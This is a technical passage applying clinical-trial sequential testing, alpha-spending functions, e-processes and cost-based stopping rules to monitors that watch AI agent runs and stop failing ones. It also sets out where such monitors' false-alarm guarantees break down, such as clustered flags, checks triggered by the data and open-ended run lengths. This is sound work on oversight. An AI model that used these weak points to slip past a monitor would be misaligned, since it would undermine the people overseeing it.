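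*Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between binding and non-binding futility boundaries. If the boundary is binding, the sponsor commits to stopping any trial that reaches it. That trial can't produce a false positive later, so the upper thresholds can be slightly lower. If the boundary is non-binding, the committee might overrule it, so the upper thresholds have to be calculated as if it didn't exist. *Group sequential designs for negative binomial outcomes* (2017) notes that trials almost always treat futility boundaries as non-binding.

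The word "futility" can cause confusion when applied to agents. If the null hypothesis is that the run is healthy, stopping a run because it will probably fail happens at the upper boundary, even though it sounds like stopping for futility. At the lower boundary, as in Wald's test, monitoring ends and the run continues. In the flag example, 40% of healthy runs have at most one flag by step 40, compared with 0.15% of runs that were failing from the start. Dropping runs with at most one flag from monitoring at that point would save many checks and miss few early failures, but, as with Wald's lower boundary, it could miss runs that go wrong later. If the monitor keeps the non-binding thresholds, it can resume checking a dropped run without breaking the false alarm guarantee.

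### Five checks on a 100-step run

Suppose an agent has a limit of 100 steps and the monitor checks it every 20 steps. The information fractions are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The flag rates are the same as before, 5% of steps in healthy runs and 20% in failing ones, and they allow exact thresholds instead of the normal approximation. The test is one-sided because only a high number of flags is a concern.

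At step 20, the Pocock-type function allows a false alarm rate of 1.48%. A healthy run has four or more flags by then with probability 1.59%, which is slightly too high, so the threshold is five flags, which a healthy run reaches with probability 0.26%. The unused alpha carries over to the next check. At step 40, a threshold of six flags brings the cumulative false alarm rate to 1.47%, within the permitted 2.62%, while five flags would bring it to 4.8%. The remaining thresholds follow the same way.

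| Step | Pocock-type: flags for an alarm | Failing runs stopped so far | O'Brien–Fleming-type: flags for an alarm | Failing runs stopped so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 37% | 8 | 3% |
| 40 | 6 | 84% | 8 | 56% |
| 60 | 7 | 97% | 8 | 93% |
| 80 | 9 | 99.0% | 9 | 98.8% |
| 100 | 11 | 99.7% | 10 | 99.8% |

Over the whole run, the false alarm rate is 4.2% for the Pocock-type rule and 3.4% for the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule. Both are below 5% because flags come in whole numbers. The two rules eventually catch nearly the same share of failing runs, but those runs last 37 steps on average under the Pocock-type rule and 50 under the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule. The Pocock-type rule, which has the flatter boundary, is therefore clearly better here. The one-sided version of Wald's test took about 26 steps, but it checked after every step.

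These figures keep the flag example's assumptions and add one: every run would reach step 100 if left alone.

### Where agent runs fit badly

**Run length is random.** A trial that has enrolled a third of its patients will usually enrol the rest, whereas an agent can end its run at any step by declaring the task finished. In the example, ending early preserves the false alarm guarantee because it only removes later chances of a false alarm, but it leaves alpha unused. If healthy runs all ended at step 40, the Pocock-type rule would have stopped 1.5% of them and the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule 0.07%. The rest of the permitted 5% would have been reserved for checks that never took place, and failing runs that also ended early would be missed unnecessarily.

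Length is also related to failure. A stuck agent may keep trying until it reaches the limit, so still running at step 80 could be evidence of failure. A test based only on flags ignores this evidence. Measuring progress as a share of the run's final length would be worse, because nobody knows that length until the run ends.

**The information fraction needs a maximum.** *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* estimates the fraction as the number of participants enrolled divided by the planned maximum. For an agent, the equivalent is the current step divided by the step limit. An agent that works until its user stops it has no such limit, and developers who set one often set it far above the length of a typical run. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a run that ends at step 60 has reached a fraction of 6%. By then the Pocock-type function has allowed a false alarm probability of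 0.49%, and the O'Brien–Fleming-type function has allowed less than one in 100 trillion.

Raising the limit during a run causes the opposite problem. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (Danzer, Rufibach and colleagues, 2025) requires that a trial spend no more alpha once it reaches its target. If a plan has spent all its alpha by step 100 and the agent then gets another 100 steps, the monitor has no alpha left for them.

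Steps are also an imperfect measure of information. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* defines statistical information as the inverse of the variance of the estimated effect. If flags come in clusters, 100 steps contain less information than 100 independent observations. When the clustering is equally strong throughout the run, the information fraction is still roughly right, but the z-scores are too large and the false alarm rate exceeds its limit.

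**The data may trigger the checks.** The Lan–DeMets method allows check times to change during a trial, as long as the changes don't depend on the results. Checking an agent every ten minutes would normally satisfy this condition. Checking it whenever a tool returns an error would violate it, because the test uses errors as evidence. In the extreme case, a monitor watches every step and runs a formal test only when the flag count looks bad. It may record only one check, but its false alarm rate is that of a monitor that tests after every step.

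Trials sometimes schedule checks based on their own data. Cancer trials, for example, often check after a target number of deaths or relapses, and Danzer and colleagues prove that this is acceptable in large trials. With many patients, the target is reached close to a date that the design determines in advance, so statisticians can treat the date as fixed. A single agent run has no large group to average over, so a burst of errors can easily bring a check forward.

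The simplest solution is a boundary that covers every step up to the limit. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) derives continuous versions of both classical boundaries, which allow a check at any time between a starting point and a fixed end. For checks at any point from step 20 to step 100, the thresholds rise only moderately, from 2.41 to about 2.7 for Pocock and from 2.04 to 2.24 for the final O'Brien–Fleming threshold. Because the boundary allows for a check at every step, it remains valid whatever prompts a check.

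Mathis and Waudby-Smith also show that group-sequential tests remain valid for some kinds of dependent data. Roughly, earlier observations may affect the next one as long as they don't change its expected value. Clustered flags violate this condition, since one flag makes the next more likely. The result also applies only to large samples, and 20 steps with an average of one flag are far from a large sample.

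### Unlimited checks with the union bound

If the run has no maximum length, the monitor can still divide alpha among infinitely many checks, provided the amounts add up to no more than alpha. One such schedule gives check k

α_k = 6α/(π²k²).

The total is exactly alpha because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the false alarm rate stays at or below alpha however the checks depend on each other.

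| Check | Permitted false alarm rate at this check, α = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% |
| 2 | 0.76% |
| 10 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.0003% |

By check 100, the two-sided threshold is a z-score of 4.67. In the flag example with a check after every step, an alarm at step 100 requires 18 flags, compared with 10 for a single test at that point. A failing run averages 20 flags by then, and 27% of failing runs have fewer than 18.

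The schedule is crude because it assumes that no run could produce a false alarm at more than one check. Its guarantee holds however the checks depend on each other, but only if the p-value at each check is correct. If flags come in clusters and the monitor calculates p-values as if the flags were independent, the union bound doesn't fix the error.

*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) allows a less strict significance level by requiring several significant results before stopping. The test stops at check t only if at least r of the checks so far were significant. A false alarm then needs r false results on the same run, so the significance level at check t can be r times as high. If 10% of the checks must be significant, the level at check 100 rises tenfold to 0.003%. Because the test has to wait for repeated results, it is unsuitable for preventing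 a single harmful action.

Bax and colleagues also prove that this method can't use the same significance level at every check of an unlimited test. If a fixed fraction u of all checks must be significant, the number required by check t is about ut. A constant level c would therefore need a share of alpha of about c/(ut) at check t. These shares are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds any alpha.

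The requirement must therefore become stricter eventually, but it can do so very slowly. The shares have a finite sum if they are proportional to 1/t^v for any v above 1. The schedule above uses v = 2. With v = 1.1, the amount at check 100 is about ten times as large, but the amount at the first check falls from 3.04% to 0.47%. The proof applies to thresholds set by adding up errors in this way, with no assumption about how the checks are related. E-processes use more knowledge of how a healthy run behaves and can keep a constant threshold of 1/α, but on a different measure of evidence.

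### Should a test spend its alpha early?

The classical spending functions control false alarms, but they were not derived to stop as soon as possible. In *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026) simulate many data sequences and use an optimiser to search for the thresholds that stop soonest. With three checks and α = 5%, the best design spent 4.49 of the 5 percentage points at the first check, compared with 2.26 for the Pocock-type function.

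| Average observations before stopping | 3 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised thresholds | 38.2 | 30.2 |
| Pocock-type | 40.1 | 33.1 |
| Uniform spending | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| O'Brien–Fleming-type | 50.2 | 45.2 |

Ham and colleagues minimised the expected number of observations when the effect is real and has one particular size, and they dropped the power requirement for this comparison. Detecting smaller effects therefore does not count in the design's favour, and a false alarm counts the same whether it comes early or late.

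The chosen effect, half a standard deviation, was also large for a test with up to 100 observations. A single test would need only about 34 observations to detect it with 90% power, and the first of the three checks came after about 33. Most of the useful evidence had therefore arrived by the first check, so it made sense to spend most of the alpha there.

He and colleagues minimised the same quantity but required a power of 80% or 90%, and limited the maximum sample size to what that power required. The best designs then spent alpha much more evenly. With three checks and 90% power, the first check came at 38% of the maximum sample size and used 38% of alpha. With 80% power, it came at 43% and used about a third of alpha. He and colleagues had ruled out functions that spend fastest at the start, because early results are unstable, but this wasn't the main reason for the difference. Without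 that restriction, the best design for 90% power spent only slightly more alpha early, and the expected sample size hardly changed.

The flag example resembles the first study more than the second. A fixed-length test meets the earlier error targets in 38 of the 100 steps. A single check at step 40 with a threshold of five flags has a false alarm rate of 4.8% and catches 92% of failing runs, but it leaves a false alarm allowance of only 0.2% for the other 60 steps. Early spending works well if failing runs fail from the start, and badly if they tend to go wrong later. Ham and colleagues say that their design is optimal only for the effect it assumes. Their optimiser handles up to about ten checks well, and they expect 50 or more to require better algorithms.

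### Use on agents so far

No published study appears to have applied a Pocock, O'Brien–Fleming or Lan–DeMets spending function to a live agent run. *StopLoss* (2026), which trains a monitor to predict failure from short stretches of an agent's actions and observations, reviews other early-stopping methods for agents. These methods use signals such as internal activations, token probabilities and execution traces, and the review mentions no classical spending function.

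The closest equivalent is the method of Ruan and colleagues, which divides its allowance for stopping successful runs among checks at the first six rounds. It tries 46,656 divisions, rather than following a formula, and keeps the one that saves the most computation on a validation set. The study compared this search with two simpler plans, one that uses the whole allowance at the best single round and one that sets the same requirement at all six.

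| Computation saved while keeping 90% of successful runs | Searched division | Best single check | Same at every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft (a crafting game), Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 8.3% |
| WebShop (simulated shopping), Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 0% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 0% |

The division of alpha found by search did best in every combination of model, environment and target. The best timing varied because the evidence arrived at different times. On TextCraft, the classifier could predict failure well in the first round, but for Llama on WebShop it was close to chance until after the second round. A standard spending function, chosen without looking at past runs, could easily spend its alpha at the wrong times.

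The poor results of the equal division don't show that uniform alpha spending would fail. Ruan and colleagues required strong statistical evidence for each threshold separately, and confirming that a check keeps 98% of successful runs takes at least 149 successful runs. A check without enough data never stopped a run. All the results also come from recorded runs of at most 20 rounds, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hundreds of steps.

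A deployer could combine the two approaches by using a calibration set to choose the thresholds for a spending function. At each check, it would choose the lowest threshold that keeps the total share of healthy past runs stopped by then within the schedule. This would account for clustered flags and varying run lengths without modeling either, as long as future runs resemble past ones. But cautious schedules would need a lot of data. With 1,000 healthy runs and five checks, the Pocock-type function allows the first threshold to stop 14 of them. The O'Brien–Fleming-type function allows only about 0.01, so no threshold based on that set could safely stop anything at the first check.

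## Tests that stay valid whenever one stops

A spending function requires a planned maximum length. The union bound doesn't, but it is calculated for the worst possible overlap between checks. An e-process, which is a running measure of evidence against the claim that a run is healthy, avoids both problems. Its alarm threshold stays at 1/α however often the monitor checks and however long the run lasts.

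### Betting that the run is failing

The usual way to build an e-process is to bet. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary wealth, and before each step it stakes part of its wealth on the step being flagged, at odds that make the bet fair if the run is healthy. In the flag example, healthy runs have flags on 5% of steps, so fair odds are 19 to 1. If the monitor stakes 15.8% of its wealth each time, a flag multiplies its wealth by 4 and a clean step multiplies it by 0.84, the same factors as in Wald's likelihood ratio. The monitor sounds the alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

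| Step | What happened | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | three clean steps | 0.60 |
| 4 | flag | 2.4 |
| 8 | four clean steps | 1.2 |
| 9 | flag | 4.8 |
| 10 | clean step | 4.0 |
| 11 | flag | 16.2 |
| 15 | four clean steps | 8.1 |
| 16 | flag | 32.6, alarm |

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The factor for a single step is an e-value because it averages 1 in a healthy run. Brannath and Fischer (2026, *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*) call a series of factors sequential e-values if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. The running product of these factors is a test supermartingale, or a test martingale if every expected value is exactly 1.

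An e-process is a non-negative process E whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but the definition of an e-process is slightly broader. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which each distribution allowed by the null has its own test supermartingale and E never exceeds any of them. This definition is useful when a deployer has two rival descriptions of a healthy run, for example one in which flags are independent and one in which they cluster. The monitor can bet against each description separately and use the smaller of the two wealths as its evidence.

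### Ville's inequality

Markov's inequality limits the false alarm rate at any one step chosen in advance. If wealth averages at most 1 at that step, it can be 20 or more in at most one run in 20. As *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) explains, this bound isn't enough for a monitor that checks wealth after every step, because different runs could reach 20 at different times.

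*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the solution to Jean Ville, who formulated test martingales in 1939. Ville's inequality, which also justified the safe boundary for Wald's test, states that, when the null hypothesis is true,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The proof is short. Suppose the monitor quits betting when its wealth first reaches b, or at step N if that comes sooner. Quitting is the same as staking nothing from then on, so the game remains fair and the expected final wealth is at most 1. Runs that reached b contribute at least b times their probability to this average, and the other runs can't contribute less than zero. Therefore

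b × P(wealth reaches b by step N) ≤ 1.

Dividing by b gives a bound of 1/b. This bound doesn't depend on N, so it also holds for a run that never ends. Setting b = 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as Markov's inequality extended to all times at once.

### What the guarantee requires of the steps

As with the safe boundary for Wald's test, the steps don't have to be independent, as long as each bet is fair or unfavourable given everything so far. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which monitors a retrieval system for language models, writes the bet in a form that makes this condition easy to see. If b is now the highest flag rate the null hypothesis allows and λ is the size of the bet, wealth is multiplied by

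- 1 + λ(1 − b) after a flag
- 1 − λb after a clean step.

With b = 0.05 and λ = 3.16, these factors are 4 and 0.84. If r is the probability that the next step is flagged, given the whole record so far, the expected factor is 1 + λ(r − b), which is at most 1 whenever r is at most b. So the guarantee holds for every run in which the conditional flag rate never exceeds 5%, even if the rate varies as the agent changes tools or reacts to its earlier mistakes.

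Zhou and colleagues rely on the same property to audit AI systems. Their auditor uses the results so far to pick the group of questions on which the system seems weakest, then tests it on those questions. Under the null hypothesis, the system reaches a required score on every sufficiently large group of questions, so the bet is fair or unfavourable whichever group the auditor picks next. In their experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

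An average flag rate of 5% isn't enough, however. If one fault causes three flags in a row, the step after the first flag is certain to be flagged, so the expected factor on that step is 4 instead of 1. The monitor can avoid this by staking nothing for two steps after any flag. If flags still make up 5% of all steps, a new fault begins on only about 1.7% of the remaining steps, so every bet is unfavourable in a healthy run. This slows detection. In a failing run where 20% of steps are flagged independently, the monitor would bet on only 71% of steps and take about 40% longer to raise the alarm.

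The condition is also hard to confirm from data. A calibration set gives average flag rates after common kinds of history, but it can't cover every history. Some healthy runs will include a difficult stretch, such as work with an unfamiliar build system, in which 15% of steps are flagged before the agent recovers. Those runs end acceptably but violate the test's null hypothesis, so Ville's inequality doesn't limit how often the test wrongly stops them.

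### Betting when the failure rate is unknown

The size of the bet doesn't affect the false alarm guarantee, but it greatly affects power. The best bet for a known failing rate, often called the Kelly bet, maximises the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. For a failing rate of 20%, it is the 15.8% stake used above.

If failing runs have flags on only 10% of their steps, this stake is too large. The log of wealth then changes by 0.10 × 1.386 − 0.90 × 0.172 = −0.016 per step on average, so wealth slowly shrinks even though the run is failing. A bet designed for a 10% rate doubles wealth at a flag and multiplies it by 0.947 at a clean step. The log of wealth then grows by 0.021 per step on average, and wealth reaches 20 after about 145 steps, ignoring overshoot.

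A mixture covers several possible failing rates. The monitor divides its initial wealth into accounts, each betting on a different rate, and adds up their values. The total is still an e-process because a sum of fair games is fair. With three equal accounts for rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, an alarm is certain once any account has grown 60-fold. Splitting the wealth adds at most about 8 steps for a run that fails at the 20% rate (ln 3 divided by the growth of 0.14 per step). It adds about 53 steps for a run that fails at the 10% rate, but the original bet would probably never have detected that run.

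Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a mixture over all bet sizes from 0 to 1. Their monitor watches agents play a repeated game and looks for evidence that a player could have earned more by acting differently, which would mean that the agents are not in equilibrium. If the average gain from deviating is at least η, the expected time for that player's wealth to reach b is at most

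12 × [ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2)]/η².

Not knowing the size of the deviation adds only a logarithmic term to the limit on detection time. The η² has a much larger effect, since halving the deviation roughly quadruples the limit.

The main alternative to mixtures is adaptive betting, in which the monitor re-estimates the failing rate before each step. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), for example, bases each bet on the running average of earlier outcomes and caps the bet's size. The monitor must set its stake before it observes the next step, because raising the stake after seeing that step's flag would make the game unfair. Monitors can also learn the whole likelihood ratio from past runs, but errors in that estimate can break the guarantee.

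### A simulation with 100 looks

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, compared an e-process with repeated significance tests on a simulated study of a reading app. Pupils joined in pairs, one with the app and one without, and the analyst checked the results after every 10 pairs up to 1,000, for a total of 100 looks. Patra and Jha simulated 20,000 studies in which the app had no effect. Their e-process was a mixture over effect sizes, weighted by a normal distribution centred on zero, and they tried three values for the distribution's spread.

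| Rule | Studies with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Stop at the first unadjusted p < 0.05 | 37.6% |
| E-process, spread 0.2 | 2.1% |
| E-process, spread 0.5 | 2.2% |
| E-process, spread 1.0 | 1.8% |
| One test at 1,000 pairs | 5.1% |

The unadjusted rule had already produced false positives in 19.5% of studies by 100 pairs. The e-processes kept the false positive rate well below the 5% limit, and Patra and Jha give three reasons. First, Ville's inequality covers unlimited monitoring, but these studies ended at 1,000 pairs. Second, the analyst looked only every 10 pairs and could miss wealth rising above 20 and falling back between looks. Third, the mixture stakes part of its wealth on effects very different from those that occur.

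A result by de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, makes it possible to check these explanations. They keep the terms that the proof of Ville's inequality throws away. For any test supermartingale, threshold b and last step N,

1 = b × P(alarm by N) + V + D + R.

V is the average overshoot, counting runs without an alarm as zero. D is the average wealth lost to unfavourable bets. R is the average wealth left in runs with no alarm by step N, counting other runs as zero. D is zero when every bet is exactly fair, and V is zero when the evidence changes smoothly. If the test can run forever and wealth eventually disappears in healthy runs, R shrinks to zero as N grows. When all three terms are zero, the false-alarm probability is exactly 5%, whatever mixture the test bets with.

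The third reason therefore can't work alone. It matters because bets on very small effects would pay off only after the study has ended, and bets on very large effects make wealth jump further between looks. The horizon can matter most. In a test by de la Peña and colleagues for a change in a data source, the false alarm rate was about 2.5% after 200 observations and 4.4% after 2,000, with the same threshold of 20.

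The flag example has a similar gap. By step 50, the e-process stops 2.6% of healthy runs, and the identity reads

1 = 0.52 + 0.37 + 0 + 0.11.

Most of the unused alpha is due to overshoot, because one flag can raise wealth from just under 20 to almost 80. De la Peña and colleagues prove that R equals the miss rate when wealth is a likelihood ratio, so the final R of 0.11 also means that 11% of failing runs have had no alarm by step 50.

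A deployer who knows that runs end at step 50 can recover some of this lost power by lowering the threshold. With an alarm at 11.5 instead of 20, the false alarm rate is 4.9% and power rises from 89% to 92%. Counting flags once at the end gives 95% power but never stops a run early. The lower threshold remains valid when steps are dependent, but not if the run continues past step 50. Dependence is safe because a flag always brings an alarm closer, so a constant flag rate of 5% is the worst case for false alarms. De la Peña and colleagues show the same trade-off in a test of a 50% rate against a 60% rate, with up to 150 observations. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 13.2 raised power from 64% to 71%, but the false alarm rate exceeded 5% if monitoring continued past observation 150.

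### The cost in power compared with planned checks

When the app in Patra and Jha's simulation raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the e-process with spread 0.5 had detected the effect in 48% of studies by 400 pairs and 92% by 1,000. A single test planned for 400 pairs would have detected it 81% of the time. But a single test can't be run until the planned sample is complete, so a test with planned interim checks is a fairer comparison.

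In *E-Values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) made that comparison by simulating trials with up to 200 patients per arm. The response rate was 30% in the control arm and either 30% or 45% in the treatment arm. The target was a one-sided false positive rate of 2.5%, so the e-process needed a wealth of 40. It bet on each pair of patients, and its wealth rose 31% if only the treated patient responded, fell 31% if only the control patient did, and otherwise stayed the same. This bet is fair whenever the two arms have the same response rate, even if that rate is unknown.

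| Rule, with 20 looks | False positive rate | Power | Average patients per arm when the treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| Bayesian threshold, adjusted by simulation | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |
| Unadjusted p-values | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |

The planned boundary detected 14 percentage points more of the real effects with almost the same average sample size. With 5 looks, the gap grew to 18 points. The gap depended even more on the size of the effect. With 5 looks, it was 2 points when the treatment raised the response rate from 10% to 30%, but 28 points when the rise was from 30% to 40%. The power of the e-process also depended on the choice of bet. With 20 looks, lowering the stake from 31% to 10% reduced its power to 12%, and raising the stake to 50% reduced it to 59%.

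Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses under continuous monitoring, where the e-process has 75% power and the planned boundary only 10%. This reversal is almost certainly an artefact. They had supposedly adjusted the boundary's false positive rate to 2.5%, but it was 4.3% in that comparison. The 4.3% rate and the 10% power match the probability that, after two patients per arm, both treated patients have responded and neither control patient has. That probability is 4.4% when the treatment has no effect and 9.9% when it works. In that case the estimated variance is zero and the z-score infinite, so no boundary can prevent a rejection. The average sample of 180 per arm also fits a rule that stops 10% of trials after two patients per arm and never stops the others. A sensible continuous boundary would start later, as the continuous O'Brien–Fleming boundary of Mathis and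 Waudby-Smith does. Its final threshold is only slightly higher than that of the version with five checks, so it should lose much less power.

For agents, how well the e-process compares with the Pocock-type rule depends on how clearly failing runs differ from healthy ones. With a fourfold difference in flag rates, which is large, the e-process stops about 99% of failing runs within 100 steps. This is nearly as many as the Pocock-type rule stops with five checks, and the e-process stops them sooner, mostly because it checks after every step. With a weaker checker, the e-process would compare less well, as it did in the trials, where the effects were smaller.

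In return, the e-process lets the monitor change its plan during a run. Brannath and Fischer show that e-processes are formally equivalent to adaptive trial designs, which allow changes partway through. At any point, α times the current wealth is the false alarm rate that the monitor may still allow for the rest of the run. Suppose an agent reaches its limit of 100 steps and the user grants another 100. With α at 5%, the monitor may apply any new test to the extra steps as long as its false alarm rate is at most 20% if wealth is 4, or 0.5% if wealth is 0.1. The monitor must choose the test before it sees the new steps, but it needn't have planned for the extension.

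Brannath and Fischer's translation into betting terms also shows why planned designs have more power. The last bet in a classical design leaves wealth at either 1/α or zero. This uses all the alpha, but a test whose wealth is zero can't continue. An e-process usually ends with wealth somewhere in between, so it can. An agent with a firm step limit probably benefits more from the extra power of a planned boundary or a lowered threshold than from being able to continue, but that ability is essential for an agent that works until its user stops it.

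### Judging an agent's decisions when its run may be cut short

E-values can also help after a run has ended. Suppose an agent makes a series of changes to live software, and its operators shut it down when the results look bad. Ordinary statistics on the agent's record would be biased because the results determined when the record ended. For this situation, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to estimate what share of the agent's decisions were correct. They assume that nobody directly observes whether a decision was correct, and that the evidence comes from noisy experiments such as repeated measurements of speed or user engagement.

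Each decision i has an unknown label θᵢ, which is 1 if the decision was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The agent's quality is a weighted sum of these labels, with weights cᵢ that the evaluator may choose after the run. For the share of correct decisions, each weight is 1 divided by the number of decisions. The evaluator places two sets of bets on every decision, one against its being correct, with net winnings Aᵢ, and one against its being incorrect, with net winnings Āᵢ. An upper estimate of quality is the sum over all decisions of

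max(cᵢ − Aᵢ, −Āᵢ).

If decision i was correct, the bets against correctness can't win on average, so the first term averages at least cᵢ. If it was incorrect, the second term averages at least zero. Either way, the sum is on average no lower than the agent's true quality. A similar construction gives a lower estimate. Both estimates remain valid even if the decisions depend on each other and the run ends at a time that depends on the data.

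Cho and colleagues build a confidence set by considering every possible assignment of correct and incorrect labels and keeping those against which the bets have won less than 1/α. The bets must be the same for every assignment, because the agent may react to its own false alarms. In their example, a misleading experiment makes a good change look bad, and the agent responds by shipping a bad fix. The assignment "good, then bad" is therefore true only when the evidence against the first change is misleadingly strong. A nominal 90% confidence set missed the true assignment 14.5% of the time when the bets were designed separately for each assignment, and 4.5% of the time when they were shared.

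Cho and colleagues tested the method on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model proposed up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, an open-source Python library for analysing networks. The evaluators timed each change on randomly generated graphs, stopping when one of its two e-processes reached 100 or after 150 paired measurements. When a change had to cut running time by at least 5% to count as correct, the lower estimate for Opus was about 15% of its changes, and the upper estimate for Haiku was 11%. The 90% confidence sets for both models stayed above zero even when the required improvement was 10%.

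The estimates favour Opus, but they are guaranteed to fall on the correct side of the true value only on average over many runs, and each model had one run. The gap between 15% and 11% therefore doesn't show a statistically significant difference, and Cho and colleagues call the experiment a case study rather than a rigorous evaluation. Early stopping in the experiment applied to the timing of each change, and no operator shut an agent down because of bad results. The method is valid in that case too, but the case study didn't test it. The method also doesn't tell an operator when to intervene, because it assesses the decisions of a run that someone has already stopped.

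## Setting the boundary by the cost of stopping early or late

Every test described so far starts from a permitted false alarm rate, usually 5%. That convention may suit a particular agent badly. A deployer can instead state the costs of stopping too early and too late, estimate what fraction of runs fail, and calculate the boundary from these.

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, set out the general problem. At each stage, the decision-maker can stop and take a definite action or pay for another observation, and a wrong action also has a cost. A programming lecture co-written by Chase Coleman solves Wald's version with dynamic programming. If p is the current probability that the run is failing, the lowest achievable expected cost J(p) satisfies

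J(p) = min{ (1 − p)K, pM, c + E[J(p′)] },

where K is the cost of wrongly declaring a run failing, M is the cost of wrongly declaring it healthy, c is the price of one more observation and p′ is the updated probability. The best rule has two thresholds on p. Since p rises and falls with the likelihood ratio, these are Wald's two boundaries in another form. A higher price per observation moves them closer together, so the test ends sooner and makes more mistakes.

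An agent run differs from this in two ways. Checking the record takes little effort, but each further step of a failing run is wasted. Most runs also end after a limited number of steps, so stopping saves less as the run goes on.

### A run with three checks

Suppose an agent has 40 steps and the monitor checks it after steps 10, 20 and 30. One run in ten is failing from the start, and the flag rates are the usual 5% for healthy runs and 20% for failing ones. Each further step of a failing run costs 1 unit. Ending a healthy run costs 40 units, because someone has to repeat it. The solution works backwards from the last check, a method called backward induction.

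Let p be the probability that the run will fail. At step 30, letting the run finish has an expected cost of 10p, and stopping it has an expected cost of 40(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 80%. Five flags bring p to 61% and six bring it to 88%, so the monitor should stop the run at the sixth flag.

Stopping at step 20 would save the remaining 20 steps. If this were the last check, the monitor should stop at any probability above 67%. But it can still stop at step 30, which makes waiting more attractive and raises the threshold to 73%. Four flags put the probability at 65% and five put it at 90%, so the monitor should stop at five.

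The value of waiting matters most at step 10. With three flags by then, the run has a 68% probability of failure. The expected cost is 12.8 units if the monitor stops the run and 20.4 if it lets the run go to the end. But if the monitor waits and then follows the best rule at the later checks, the expected cost is 12.1, including 6.8 for the next ten steps. The monitor should therefore wait, even though the run is probably failing.

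| Check | Probability of failure needed to stop | Flags needed | Probability needed if failing runs risk harm | Flags needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 69% | 4 | 17% | 2 |
| Step 20 | 73% | 5 | 19% | 3 |
| Step 30 | 80% | 6 | 27% | 5 |

Without the risk of harm, the best rule stops only 0.5% of healthy runs and 59% of failing ones. Counting both kinds of mistake, it costs 3.09 units per run started, compared with 4 if no runs are stopped. Lowering each threshold by one flag raises power to 78%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 2.9% and the cost to 3.35. Lowering them by two flags is worse than having no monitor, because false alarms at step 10 alone would cost 3.1 units per run, while stopping could save at most 3.

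In the last two columns, each further step of a failing run also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing irreversible damage as bad as 10,000 wasted steps, which raises the step's expected cost from 1 unit to 11. The monitor should then stop some runs that are probably healthy. Its false alarm rate rises to 12% and its power to 87%. Only 44% of its alarms are correct, but no other rule based on these checks has a lower expected cost.

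The flag thresholds depend only on the prior odds of failure multiplied by the cost of a failing step and divided by the cost of ending a healthy run. A higher failure rate therefore has the same effect as a higher cost per failing step. If half of all runs fail and there is no risk of harm, the thresholds are again two, three and five flags.

*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a paper on early failure alerts for dialogues and agents, proves that giving more weight to accuracy relative to delay never makes the optimal rule stop a run sooner. The proof doesn't require independent flags or a threshold rule, so this result holds in more realistic cases where the numbers above would not.

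Gathering evidence stops being worthwhile when the possible harm is large enough. In the example, if a failing step costs more than 36 units, the first ten steps have a higher expected cost than refusing to start the run. The deployer then needs either a check on each action before it happens or an agent with fewer permissions.

The probabilities also have to be estimated. In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) solve an agent's recurring decisions in advance from estimated probabilities and stated costs. In a simulated coding task, they asked a language model for the probabilities and gave its estimates to a solver. The resulting decisions were as good as those based on the true probabilities, and better than the model's own choices. But the gain from optimising can be small. For sorting failed software tests at Mozilla, their solution cost roughly as much as a simple routine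 of rerunning a test once and then referring it to a person.

### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

The backward-induction rule uses the current probability of failure and does not depend on why the monitor looked at that moment. Bayesians consider this correct. Suppose a run has four flags in 16 steps. The likelihood ratio is 32.6, so a 10% prior probability of failure rises to 78%. A Bayesian reports 78% whether the monitor had always planned to look at step 16 or stopped there because the ratio had just passed 20.

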